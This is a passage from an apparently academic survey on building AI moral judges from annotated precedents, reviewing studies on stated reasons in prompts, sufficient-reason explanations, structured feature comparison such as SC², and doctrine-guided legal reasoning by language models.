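Language models can also propose the features. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) worked with 174 US decisions on whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a driver. They gave models the reasoning from 50 of the decisions, ten at a time, and asked for factors that supported the courts' conclusions. Either a person new to this area of law or a language model then merged and reworded the suggested factors. To evaluate the resulting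 lists, the researchers had models mark which factors were present in each case, then trained two standard statistical classifiers to predict the court's decision from those marks.

They scored the predictions with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When an expert marked the cases using an existing list by legal researchers, the two classifiers scored 0.56 and 0.66. When Llama 3 marked the cases using the same list, they scored 0.52 and 0.61. The list that the person had refined gave 0.56 and 0.46 when Llama marked the cases, and about 0.3 when GPT-4o did. The fully automatic lists reached 0.36 at best. The models date from 2024. A fifth of the cases were held out for testing, so each score is based on about 35 decisions, and small differences between scores mean little.

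The test also measures only whether a factor helps predict decisions across many cases, while an annotation must identify what decided a particular case. In the concealment precedents, "hospital" would help predict the decisions without having decided any of them. A factor's wording can also be too broad. One refined factor, "Nervous Behavior and Evasive Answers", covers both a driver who sweats and a driver whose story keeps changing. If an annotator marks it as the deciding feature of a case about a changing story, that case becomes a precedent for detaining someone who is merely nervous.

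### Several reasons that each suffice

Even a correct deciding feature can mislead if it was not the only one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this with explanations of denied requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact bars admission. Gemma 4 correctly cited the assets to explain the denial, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be denied again because of the home.

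Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the features it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. Suppose a denial has the reasons R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, …, R<sub>k</sub>, each a smallest set of facts that is enough to cause it, leaving out whatever defines the request itself. If C is the set of cited features that the person may change, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

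> C ∩ R<sub>i</sub> ≠ ∅ for every i

C must be a hitting set, meaning that it includes at least one feature from every reason. If it misses a reason entirely, that reason still holds even if the person changes every feature in C. In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so citing only the assets misses the second. A single reason is enough only when it shares a feature with each of the others.

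Arunkumar applied this condition to seven sets of rules for software permissions, food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the denials with two or more correct reasons. In the seventh, which governs access to code on GitHub, the reasons share a feature, so any one of them was enough. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates among real applicants.

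Twenty language models then explained denials of this kind. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would still have left the person denied after acting on them. Three AI judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating the explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Someone reviewing annotations could similarly ask whether the verdict would change if the deciding feature were gone, as well as whether the feature is present.

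A judge may misread a precedent's "deciding feature" as "the only thing that made this wrong". Suppose the patient's request in the diagnosis case would have been enough by itself, and the annotator mistakenly marked it as merely supporting. In a new case, a patient asks for their blood type out of curiosity, with nothing depending on the answer, and the doctor refuses. A judge that sees only the reason marked as deciding might conclude that the refusal is acceptable because that feature is missing. Horty's rules don't permit this inference, since a precedent whose reason is absent leaves the new case open, but a language model may draw it anyway.

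Listing both features as deciding is not enough either, because the list could mean that each suffices or that they only suffice together. The difference changes what the precedent forces:

| Reason recorded for the diagnosis case | Hidden job cut (matters to a decision, not requested) | Blood type (requested, matters to no decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on a decision | wrong | open |
| Patient asked | open | wrong |
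| Both, only together | open | open |
| Either one alone | wrong | wrong |

In Horty's notation, the last row amounts to storing the precedent twice, with the same facts but a different R each time. An annotation could record this with the words "each sufficient alone".

When Arunkumar asked the models to name every rule that caused the denial, the share of recourse-valid explanations rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had room to improve. But the small models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and for ten of the 11 small models, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the denial. The instruction also worked less well when a denial had more reasons. The small models' explanations were valid 90% of the time with two reasons and 43% of the time with four or more.

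In these systems, a program can calculate every sufficient reason from the rules, but no such program exists for moral precedents. An annotator who writes that the patient's request alone would have been enough is judging a case that nobody decided, in which the patient asks and nothing depends on the answer. Other annotators may judge that case differently.

### Agreement on verdicts without agreement on reasons

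Such disagreement is one reason to use precedents. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who uses the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for when people agree on how to decide a case but disagree about the theory behind the decision. One person may condemn the doctor's silence because patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and another because it destroys trust in doctors. To write a principle, they would have to settle which of them is right or choose words vague enough to cover both views, but they can record the case and its verdict without doing either.

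The argument is an objection to annotation as well as to principles, because a deciding feature is a small principle attached to a case. Asking people to name one reopens the dispute that the verdict had let them avoid. If the annotator names the right to decide as the deciding feature, people who care about trust may reasonably feel that the record misrepresents what they agreed to.

One reply is that an annotation can record rival reasons. It could say that six of ten annotators based the verdict on the patient's right to decide and four on trust in doctors. This differs from a case with several sufficient reasons, because here the annotators reject each other's reasons. The disagreement makes no difference when both reasons apply to a new case. It does make a difference in the job cut case, because the employee has a decision to make but trust in doctors is not at stake.

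The developer then has to tell the judge what to do with a divided record, and each option gives something up:

- If the judge may extend the precedent only when every rival reason is present, the effective reason is all of them combined. With enough rivals, it grows to include every feature that favoured the verdict, and the reason-based rule becomes the verdict-only rule again.
- If any one of the reasons is enough, the precedent will govern cases to which most of the annotators would not have extended it.
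- If the majority's reason counts, the developer has settled a moral dispute by a vote among annotators, some of whom may only have agreed to the verdict.

Rival reasons also take more work to collect, since at least two people have to annotate each precedent independently. Franzone and colleagues left this to future work for their 471 opinions, though they mention an earlier legal dataset, RaVE, which contains rationales from two experts and an analysis of where they disagree.

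A store of verdicts alone would avoid these drawbacks, but the judge would still have to decide whether the diagnosis case applies to the job cut, and either answer would side with one group of annotators without anyone noticing. If the store also includes the annotators' conflicting reasons, the judge can report that the precedent doesn't settle the new case, and the developer can ask people for a verdict on the job cut.

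## How far stated reasons in the examples reduce wrong analogies

Annotation is worthwhile only if the judge then uses the recorded features to decide new cases. Researchers have tested this mostly on simpler tasks, such as classifying reviews, and hardly at all on moral questions.

### Measuring which feature a judge follows

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave models examples in which two features predict the recorded verdict equally well, as "hospital" and the deciding feature do in the four concealment precedents. They then tested the models on disambiguating cases and counted how many verdicts followed each feature. For a feature h,

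> h-accuracy = test cases in which the verdict is the one h predicts ÷ all test cases

With only two possible verdicts, every disambiguating case counts for one feature or the other, so the two h-accuracies add up to 100%.

The farewell party and the job cut make up the smallest possible test. A judge that excuses the hospital staff and condemns the manager scores 100% for the deciding feature and 0% for "hospital", and the opposite verdicts reverse those scores. A judge scores 50% for each feature if it condemns both, or if it excuses both because the person will find out soon anyway. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the judge mixes the two features, follows a third one, or gives every case the same verdict.

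Suppose a developer writes ten cases about harmless hospital secrets and ten about secrets outside hospitals that bear on someone's decision. Given bare precedents, the judge condemns three of the first kind and eight of the second, so it follows the deciding feature in 7 + 8 of the 20 cases, or 75%. Given annotated precedents, it condemns one and nine, so the annotations raise its score by 15 points, to 9 + 9 of 20, or 90%. If they had only made the judge stricter, and it had condemned five and ten, its score would still be 75%. A test with only the second kind of case would have shown this stricter judge improving from 80% to 100%.

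### Explanations in prompts for GPT-3

Si and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had further training in following instructions. Both models are now outdated, but few later studies have separated the competing features as clearly.

In one prompt, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants, so a model could classify by sentiment or by subject. The test items included positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Other prompts asked whether a comment is toxic, whether one sentence follows from another (the *inference* task), or whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes. The researchers used the term *default feature* for the feature each dataset is meant to teach, and paired it with alternatives such as length, capital letters or the presence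 of a certain word. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight for each answer, and the results are averages over three random sets of examples and 1,200 test items.

The researchers then tried four ways of steering the models towards one of the two features:

- Label words replaced the answers 1 and 0 with words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- An instruction at the top of the prompt described the feature and told the model to use it.
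- An explanation after each example named the feature, as in "The comment is toxic. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- Disambiguating examples, in which the two features disagree and the answer follows the intended one, replaced half of the 16.

The table gives the h-accuracy for the intended feature without any help, and the points that each method added.

| | davinci, to default | text-davinci-002, to default | davinci, to alternative | text-davinci-002, to alternative |
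|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Explanations did best in the last column, where they raised text-davinci-002 from 30.5% to 64.3%. More than a third of its verdicts still followed the default feature. When the researchers steered the same model towards the default feature, explanations added only 6.9 points, less than an instruction or disambiguating examples. (The default columns leave out the reviews, where both models already followed sentiment almost every time.)

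Which column is more relevant to an AI judge depends on what its precedents record. A model might expect a reason like "The hidden fact bears on a decision the patient is entitled to make" in a moral case, so recording it is more like steering towards the default. An online community with an unusual rule, such as a ban on medical advice even when it is correct, needs something closer to the last column.

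#### Features the model could not pick up

The averages conceal large differences between features. These are the h-accuracies for text-davinci-002 with and without explanations:

| Task | Feature named in the explanations | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | genre of the text | 34.1% | 83.9% |
| Inference | length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 53.8% |
| Inference | negation in the second sentence | 34.7% | 43.8% |
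| Inference | word overlap between the sentences | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Reviews | final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| Comments | religion mentioned | 58.0% | 94.3% |
| Comments | toxicity | 45.9% | 60.6% |

Explanations added about 50 points for genre and 3.1 for word overlap. In davinci, the base model, explanations that named word overlap lowered h-accuracy from 69.5% to 50.0%. A model that gave every item the same answer would score 50%, so davinci may have stopped using either feature. Si and colleagues suspect that word overlap is harder for models to recognise. Even when an explanation names a feature, the model still has to recognise whether a new case has it.

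Classifying comments is the closest of these tasks to moral judgment, and its results, in the last two rows of the table, are discouraging. Text-davinci-002 readily learned to sort comments by the religion they mention, but when the explanations named toxicity instead, it followed toxicity in only 60.6% of the disambiguating comments. Recognising toxicity takes judgment, as does deciding whether a hidden fact bears on a decision someone is entitled to make, whereas the word "hospital" is as easy to spot as the name of a religion. Current models recognise toxicity and moral considerations far better than GPT-3 did, so the gap has probably narrowed, but annotations are likely to work least well for the features that are hardest to recognise.

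#### Explanations that state the rule

The explanations were templates, with one sentence following every toxic comment in a prompt and another following every non-toxic comment. After 16 examples, the model had read the rule for toxic comments eight times and the rule for non-toxic comments eight times. Each example also put a statement about the feature before the answer, which could encourage the model to check for the feature in the new item before answering. The experiment therefore can't separate three possible benefits: learning why each example was decided as it was, being told the rule, and writing about the feature before answering.

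Annotated precedents in a real store would be harder for the judge to use than these templates. One case may depend on the patient's right to decide, another on a broken promise, and a third on a risk to someone else. The judge has to work out which recorded feature applies to the new case, whereas text-davinci-002 had only one feature to consider.

### Free-text explanations on adversarial tests

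Later studies used explanations written for each example. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on inference and on recognising paraphrases. The prompt contained eight examples from ordinary datasets, but most of the test sets were adversarial, built to catch models that rely on surface patterns. The explanations came from people, from ChatGPT without guidance, or from ChatGPT after it had seen one human explanation for each possible answer.

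The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets, two of which were ordinary.

| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, unguided | ChatGPT, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

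Guided explanations helped every model, by 3.3 to 7.3 points. Human explanations lowered the average for three of the five models, and unguided ones lowered it for four. The human explanations hurt because models that read them tended to write explanations that merely repeated the two sentences they were comparing. The unguided ones hurt because they were long, and models that imitated them contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for shorter explanations, Mistral's average rose from 46.4% to 56.2%. Human raters had mostly preferred ChatGPT's explanations to the human ones, so an annotation that reviewers like may still be a poor guide for an AI judge.

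He and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have helped. In one version they swapped the explanations within a prompt so that each was paired with the wrong example, and in another they used human explanations of unrelated items. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with either kind than with no explanations, so longer prompts alone did not produce the gain. This doesn't show that the matching explanations taught the model anything about the examples, because false explanations can hurt performance even if true ones don't improve it.

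The researchers also tested three methods that retrieve examples similar to the test item. On ordinary inference, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was between 71.4% and 77.4% with these methods, compared with 71.9% with randomly chosen examples. On the adversarial inference sets, all three methods lowered its accuracy, from 61.4% to between 56.0% and 59.5%, while adding guided explanations to random examples raised it to 69.8%. Similar examples seem to help when surface resemblance is a good guide and hurt when it isn't. Annotation is meant to correct this weakness. However, the researchers did not test retrieved examples with explanations, the combination that a judge with a store of annotated examples would use.

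#### Reasons for every possible answer

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extended the method. For each example, they had GPT-4o explain the correct answer and then each wrong answer as if it were correct. They then prompted the model to explore the reasons for all the answers and choose the one with the most valid reasoning. An annotation that lists outweighed features also preserves what could be said for the losing side, but it includes only considerations that the annotator thinks had some force, while GPT-4o had to argue for every wrong answer, whether or not a good argument existed.

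They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two Gemini models, on eight adversarial sets. For each model, explaining every answer beat both bare examples and single explanations on six to eight of the sets. They also ran a control that the 2023 study lacked, in which GPT-4o saw bare examples and an instruction to think step by step. These are its accuracies on the three rounds of ANLI, a difficult inference test:

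| Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare examples | 70.7% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Correct answer explained | 75.6% | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| Bare examples, "think step by step" | 74.9% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Bare examples, asked to consider reasons for each answer | 74.4% | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Every answer explained | 77.4% | 67.6% | 67.7% |

Single explanations had no clear advantage over bare examples once the model reasoned in writing in both conditions. Most of the apparent benefit of stated reasons may therefore have come from thinking before answering. Explaining every answer still scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher, although in rounds 1 and 2 the step-by-step scores varied by about that much or more between sets of examples. Honda and Oka found that when they only asked for reasons for each answer, GPT-4o often gave ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It seems to have learned a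 procedure from the examples that it did not learn from the instruction alone.

Explaining every answer in the examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on paraphrases from the same source as the examples, from 83.7% with examples without explanations to 78.9%. On adversarial paraphrases, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 70.9%. An AI judge would probably see many more ordinary cases than adversarial ones, so a developer should measure accuracy on both.

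Neither study reports h-accuracy. The examples did not contain two features that fit the answers equally well, and a model can improve on an adversarial test just by reading more carefully. The results measure accuracy on difficult cases, which is related to spurious analogies but broader.

### Training a model to give reasons

Developers can also train a judge on annotated precedents instead of showing them in the prompt. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six small models (140 to 774 million parameters) to give an answer and then a reason, using reasons supplied by people. They used 1,000 to 100,000 training examples for inference and 1,000 to 7,598 for commonsense questions.

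For the BART and GPT-2 models, learning to give reasons made inference more robust when there were few training examples. With many examples, it tended to make the models rely more on misleading patterns, although this effect was mostly absent in the largest BART model. Results were mixed for the T5 models and the commonsense questions. Within each model family, larger models generally gained more. The models wrote the reason after the answer, so it could not guide that answer, and any benefit had to come from training.

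The content of the reasons also mattered here. Ross and colleagues trained the larger BART model on 1,000 inference examples and tested it on hard items, in which words that usually go with one answer appear with another. Matching reasons raised its accuracy by 2.0 points from 73.8%, and shuffled reasons lowered it by 2.5. On hard commonsense questions, reasons why the right answer is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while reasons why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7. These differences are small, with standard errors of one to two points.

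The loss from discussing wrong answers seems to conflict with the gain Honda and Oka found, but their models were much larger, learned from the prompt rather than from training, and weighed an argument *for* each answer before choosing. So a line about outweighed features may not help in training, even though it helps in a prompt.

A model may also need training to use a note about a surface feature. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied image tasks with misleading features, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matches the bird. They trained a small network on many artificial tasks with similar misleading features. The network became more robust when each example also included the value of the misleading feature, much as an annotation might mark the hospital setting. It handled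 new tasks perfectly if the researchers had generated them in a similar way, but it was less reliable on other kinds. Training had taught the network how to use such notes, whereas a general-purpose judge has to interpret the word "irrelevant" from the prompt.

### Moral examples with and without rationales

No published study seems to have compared a judge's scores on disambiguating cases when it is given the same moral precedents with and without their deciding features. The refund audit by Yao and colleagues shows how strongly recorded verdicts can influence a judge, but its precedents did not include reasons.

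*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether stated reasons reduce wrong analogies. It compares ten prompt styles on four models from 2025. One style includes up to five moral examples with their verdicts, and another adds a rationale of one to three sentences to each example. In one example, someone takes cigarettes from their father, who had asked for help in moments of weakness. The rationale cites the father's prior consent, which an annotator would record as a deciding feature.

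They used three sets of moral cases. ETHICS consists of short everyday scenarios. Scruples contains longer disputes from Reddit, with five possible answers about who is at fault. The third set consists of 200 ETHICS scenarios with small edits. Half of the edits change the right verdict, for example by having someone put sugar instead of shampoo in another person's coffee. Each cell gives accuracy without rationales, then with them.

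| Model | ETHICS | Scruples | Edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% → 95.9% | 53.5% → 56.8% | 96.5% → 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.9% → 91.1% | 57.1% → 65.6% | 91.0% → 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% → 91.5% | 47.3% → 60.0% | 91.5% → 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.9% → 92.4% | 58.7% → 53.0% | 91.0% → 92.0% |

Rationales made little difference on the easy scenarios and helped three of the four models on the disputes. The rationales also show the models how to reason in writing, which could explain part of that gain. Thomas and colleagues did not test examples without rationales alongside a request to reason. But when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without any examples, accuracy on Scruples rose only for Claude, so Gemini's gain of 12.7 points probably has another source.

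The edited scenarios are the most relevant to spurious analogies, because a judge that goes by overall resemblance will miss the edit. Rationales didn't help on these scenarios. GPT-4.1 got seven more of the 200 wrong, and the other changes were smaller, though the researchers ran each prompt only once. There may have been little for the rationales to correct, because nothing in the examples was designed to mislead the models and the scores were already high.

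A rationale may also misstate why people gave the verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the grounds that people and language models select for the same moral verdict. In its toll booth example, everyone rejected a driver's excuse involving a stolen car. Most people rejected it because it had nothing to do with the duty, while all the models classified the case as morally wrong. If a model annotated this precedent, a judge that followed the annotation could extend the verdict to cases in which people would have accepted the excuse.

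A model may also be able to state the right rule without applying it. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on images with two conflicting cues. Five solved examples barely changed which cue the models used. The researchers then asked the models to state the rule behind the answers in the same examples. In one conflict, between a top and a bottom cue, Gemma 4 12B named the rule in most of its explanations, but it answered by the bottom cue whichever one the examples followed. The question revealed that there was a rule to find, which made stating it easier than applying it unprompted. Moral cases in text are a different task, but a judge could likewise repeat the deciding feature correctly and still decide by the hospital setting.

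### Controls needed to credit an annotation

A test on the concealment precedents would need several versions of the prompt, all scored on the same new disambiguating cases:

| Version of the prompt | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Bare precedents | which feature the judge follows without help |
| Bare precedents, judge reasons in writing | how much comes from the judge's own reasoning |
| Annotated precedents, judge reasons in writing | the effect of the annotations beyond that |
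| True but irrelevant notes of the same length | whether any additional text has an effect |
| Annotations exchanged between precedents | whether the reasons have to fit the facts |
| Bare precedents, deciding feature stated once as an instruction | whether a written principle does as well |
| Bare precedents, with the farewell party replacing the surprise party | whether a better choice of cases does as well |

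The annotations have to be swapped between cases with different verdicts. The nurse's case and the doctor's case have the same deciding feature, so swapping their annotations would leave both true. Another version of the test could name "hospital" as the deciding feature. If the judge follows that annotation as readily as the real one, it isn't checking whether the annotation makes moral sense, and a mistaken annotator could mislead it just as easily.

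The last row of the table tests a matched pair of cases, the farewell party and the medication error, which are both set in a hospital but have opposite verdicts. In the experiments on GPT-3, disambiguating examples steered text-davinci-002 towards the default feature somewhat better than explanations did. Tong and colleagues found that identifying examples worked better than ambiguous ones, both for national sports and for companies and the people associated with them.

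Cases without stated reasons can fail badly, though, when a model strongly favors a different feature. When Si and colleagues wanted text-davinci-002 to judge reviews by their final punctuation mark, they replaced half the examples with ones whose labels contradicted the sentiment. The model's h-accuracy for punctuation rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%, compared with 49.5% when explanations named the feature. Matched pairs also become impractical as the number of surface features grows. A pair that rules out "hospital" doesn't show whether the judge is relying on the victim's age or the length of the description, and each of these would need its own pair.

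The test must also prevent the judge from scoring well by copying the precedents' verdicts. In the refund audit, DeepSeek's agreement with the human annotators rose by 20.5 points when all three precedents had the verdict the annotators chose for the new request, and fell by 18.6 when they had the opposite one. If most precedents in a test share the correct verdict for the new case, annotations could raise the score just by making the judge rely more on the precedents. The correct verdict should therefore differ from that of the most similar precedent in half the test cases.

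If a single instruction worked as well as the annotations in such a test, the developer could write down the principle instead of annotating each precedent. That result would apply to a handful of precedents with the same deciding feature, but no single instruction could replace hundreds of cases decided by different features. Their annotations would have to be compared with a list of principles, which judges would still have to interpret.

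## Making the judge list features before it compares cases

A developer whose precedents have no annotations can use a structured comparison prompt, which has the judge find the features itself for each new case. The judge lists the features, sorts them into shared and unshared, states which differences matter, and then gives a verdict.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), on legal reasoning in language models, treats a case much as Horty does, as a set of features with an outcome. This makes the sorting exact. If F<sub>1</sub> is the set for the new case and F<sub>2</sub> the set for the precedent, the three groups are

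> shared: F<sub>1</sub> ∩ F<sub>2</sub>
> only in the new case: F<sub>1</sub> \ F<sub>2</sub>
> only in the precedent: F<sub>2</sub> \ F<sub>1</sub>

The two lists usually won't use the same words, so a program usually can't do this sorting by matching them. "About to sign a mortgage" and "has to choose a treatment" match only if someone describes both as "faces a decision the person is entitled to make". The wording can also be too broad, as it can in an annotation. For example, "someone hides a fact from someone else" fits every concealment case.

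### A prompt for the hidden job cut

Suppose the judge has two precedents, the withheld diagnosis (A, "wrong") and the surprise party (B, "acceptable"). After the facts of all three cases, the prompt could read:

> 1. List the features of the new case that could count for or against calling it wrong. Quote the words that show each one.
> 2. Do the same for A and B.
> 3. For each past case, list the features it shares with the new case, those only the new case has, and those only the past case has. No feature may appear in two of these lists.
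> 4. For each unshared feature, state whether it could change the verdict, and why.
> 5. Give a verdict on the new case, "wrong" or "acceptable".

Leaving out the quotations, the judge's answer might look like this:

| | A: withheld diagnosis | B: surprise party |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the job cut | The hidden fact bears on a decision the person is entitled to make | Takes place at work; the person will find out soon |
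| Only in the job cut | Takes place at work; the person will find out soon | The hidden fact bears on a decision the person is entitled to make |
| Only in the past case | Takes place in a hospital; the patient asked; the doctor wanted to prevent distress | The person would be glad of the surprise |
| Differences that matter | None. The employee had no reason to ask, and finding out after signing is too late. | The decision. The employee may take on a debt they can't repay. |
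| Verdict on the job cut | wrong | |

In the fourth step, the judge has to guess what an annotation would have recorded. In this case, it guesses that the patient's request was not necessary for the verdict. But the guess is now written down, so a reader can challenge it.

### SC²: a table of differences before the choice

SC², short for structured comparative reasoning, is an early system of this kind. *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to choose between two summaries, two chatbot responses, or two news documents retrieved for a query. These tasks involve no precedent and no recorded verdict to copy, so the results are evidence about whether listing and sorting features improves a choice between two texts, and only indirect evidence about spurious analogies.

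SC² has three parts. An *aspect model* proposes aspects of the texts to compare, each a short phrase. For each aspect, a *comparison model* lists what only the first text has, what only the second has, and what they share. A *preference model* then reads the resulting table and picks a text. The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google model, for the first two parts and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for the third.

The judge must not list the same property as both shared and distinct. Yan and colleagues introduced this rule because models that reasoned step by step contradicted themselves. In their example, a model says both responses have a property and later counts it as a strength of only one. A judge of concealment cases could make the same mistake by noting that the doctor and the party planners both meant well, and then excusing only the planners for meaning well.

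To find a table that follows the rule, the researchers sampled eight for each pair of texts. Language models are unreliable at scoring consistency on a scale, so a model instead compared two tables at a time and picked the more consistent one. If l′(c, c′) is 1 when table c is at least as consistent as table c′ and 0 otherwise, the best table in the set C is the one that wins the most comparisons:

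> c* = argmax<sub>c ∈ C</sub> Σ<sub>c′ ≠ c</sub> l′(c, c′)

Running every comparison takes 56 model calls. A knockout tournament takes seven, with four in the first round, two in the second and one final, but it can miss the best table when the model's preferences are circular. In a test on 100 items, accuracy was 63% with a table picked at random, 71% with the tournament winner, and 73% with the full set of comparisons.

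These are the main results with GPT-4 as the preference model:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | News ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 65.63% | 62.60% | 58.85% | 52.00% |
| Direct prompt with aspects | 65.44% | 60.60% | 60.97% | 55.64% |
| "Think step by step" | 68.54% | 63.00% | 60.56% | 59.64% |
| Step by step, majority of eight answers | 69.90% | 64.00% | 60.76% | 61.82% |
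| SC² | 72.25% | 66.60% | 62.98% | 64.73% |

Listing aspects had no effect by itself on summaries and helpfulness, so the gain on those tasks must have come from something else. On harmlessness, the closest of these tasks to moral judgment, the aspects alone produced about half of the gain. But with GPT-3.5, they lowered harmlessness accuracy from 58.15% to 53.72%. On news ranking, step-by-step reasoning accounts for 7.6 points of the 12.7-point gain.

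SC² beat the best alternative in each column by 2.0 to 2.9 points. On harmlessness, the lead amounts to five of 249 items. SC² also used more computation than most of the alternatives. The researchers ran a fairer comparison on 100 items, with GPT-4 in every role, five worked examples in the prompt, and equal numbers of model calls. The majority vote was slightly ahead with eight calls (69.4% to 68.5%), but SC² led with 24 calls (81.2% to 79.6%).

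A single table without the consistency check did no better than the simpler methods. Most structured comparison prompts would ask only once for a list of similarities and differences, so they may achieve little unless the model is good at keeping the list consistent. Current models are probably much better at this than PaLM 2 was, but they also do more reasoning unprompted before they answer, so the table adds less.

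The preference model also saw the two original texts, and its instructions allowed but didn't require it to use the table. GPT-4 could have ignored the table and decided from the texts, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that its stated reasons were faithful.

### Fixed and open feature lists

Yan and colleagues tried two kinds of aspect model. The open one generated new aspects for every pair of texts. For the fixed one, PaLM 2 extracted aspects from 50 pairs in advance and merged them into five for the whole task. The fixed aspects did better in nine of ten comparisons, each time by less than a point, and tied in the tenth. They also took less computation because they were prepared only once.

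Fixed lists of features are already common. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), AI judges that score features typically get them from the prompt, an existing taxonomy or a user's rubric, and never discover them from the data. A fixed list also helps with precedents because the judge describes every case in the same words, so shared features match.

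Its weakness is that moral cases vary more than summaries do. A developer who drew up a list from hospital cases might include consent, urgency and the patient's wishes but leave out debt, and the judge would then have nowhere to record the mortgage.

An open list could include the mortgage, along with much that doesn't matter. Gray and colleagues compared the factors that language models proposed for drug-trafficking stops with an existing expert list. The list refined by Llama 3 included six factors that matched no expert factor and missed eight that the experts had listed. Some of the extra factors had no legal meaning, and the researchers fault the models for failing to discount phrases that are merely common in the opinions. The list refined by a person new to the field also had some meaningless factors. But the procedure did find a plausible new factor about disguise or deception, which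 the expert list covered only loosely under suspicious luggage.

A developer can combine the two by giving the judge a fixed list and letting it add features, as long as the judge explains why each addition could affect the verdict. If reviewers keep seeing the same addition, it probably belongs on the fixed list.

### What the judge sees while it lists features

A judge that reads "wrong" next to the doctor's case may look only for features that make the case wrong and leave out the kind motive. To avoid this, the developer can hide the recorded verdicts during the first three steps and reveal them at the fourth. The judge needs them at that point because it can't conclude that a kind motive failed to excuse the doctor without knowing that the verdict was "wrong".

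Even when the verdicts are hidden, the facts of one case can affect how the judge describes another. In the refund audit by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek described the same hot-water problem differently depending on which precedent it had read, and either description could have ended up in a feature list. The judge could list the features of the new case in a separate call, before it reads any precedent. Yao and colleagues did not ask for feature lists, so it remains to be tested whether this removes the effect.

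Research on judges that compare two responses also gives some support for separate extraction. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites work in which seeing both responses together improved agreement with humans, because each response gave the judge a reference point for the other. But it also cites work in which judges that saw both responses were more biased towards superficial traits such as length and tone. The length bias may no longer affect the best models, since *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordier answers in cheap models but none in frontier models. In the refund audit, however, the facts of other cases influenced even the largest models.

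A judge that lists each case's features separately can miss relevant ones. If it reads only the job-cut case, it has little reason to write down that the employee didn't ask, because only the diagnosis case makes a request seem relevant. A second pass can fix this by having the judge check every feature on either list against the other case and mark it as present, absent or unknown.

### Doctrine and similar passages in human rights cases

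Courts have procedures that require a judge to answer a set series of questions before reaching a result. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether such a structure helps language models. They used 13 cases on freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, seven models (counting GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort as two) read a short summary of the facts, decided whether the state had violated this freedom, and justified the decision.

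In the six treatments, the models received different material besides the facts:

- The baseline added nothing.
- A checklist set out the stages of the legal test, with 16 questions to consider.
- Similarity retrieval added passages from the Court's guide to its own case law that resembled the case.
- Structural retrieval used a network linking each stage of the test to its questions, rulings and examples. A model chose three to seven starting points from 22 permitted elements and collected what was connected to them.
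- A combined version gave the results of both searches in separate sections.
- A merged version had GPT-5 turn both into an outline for the case.

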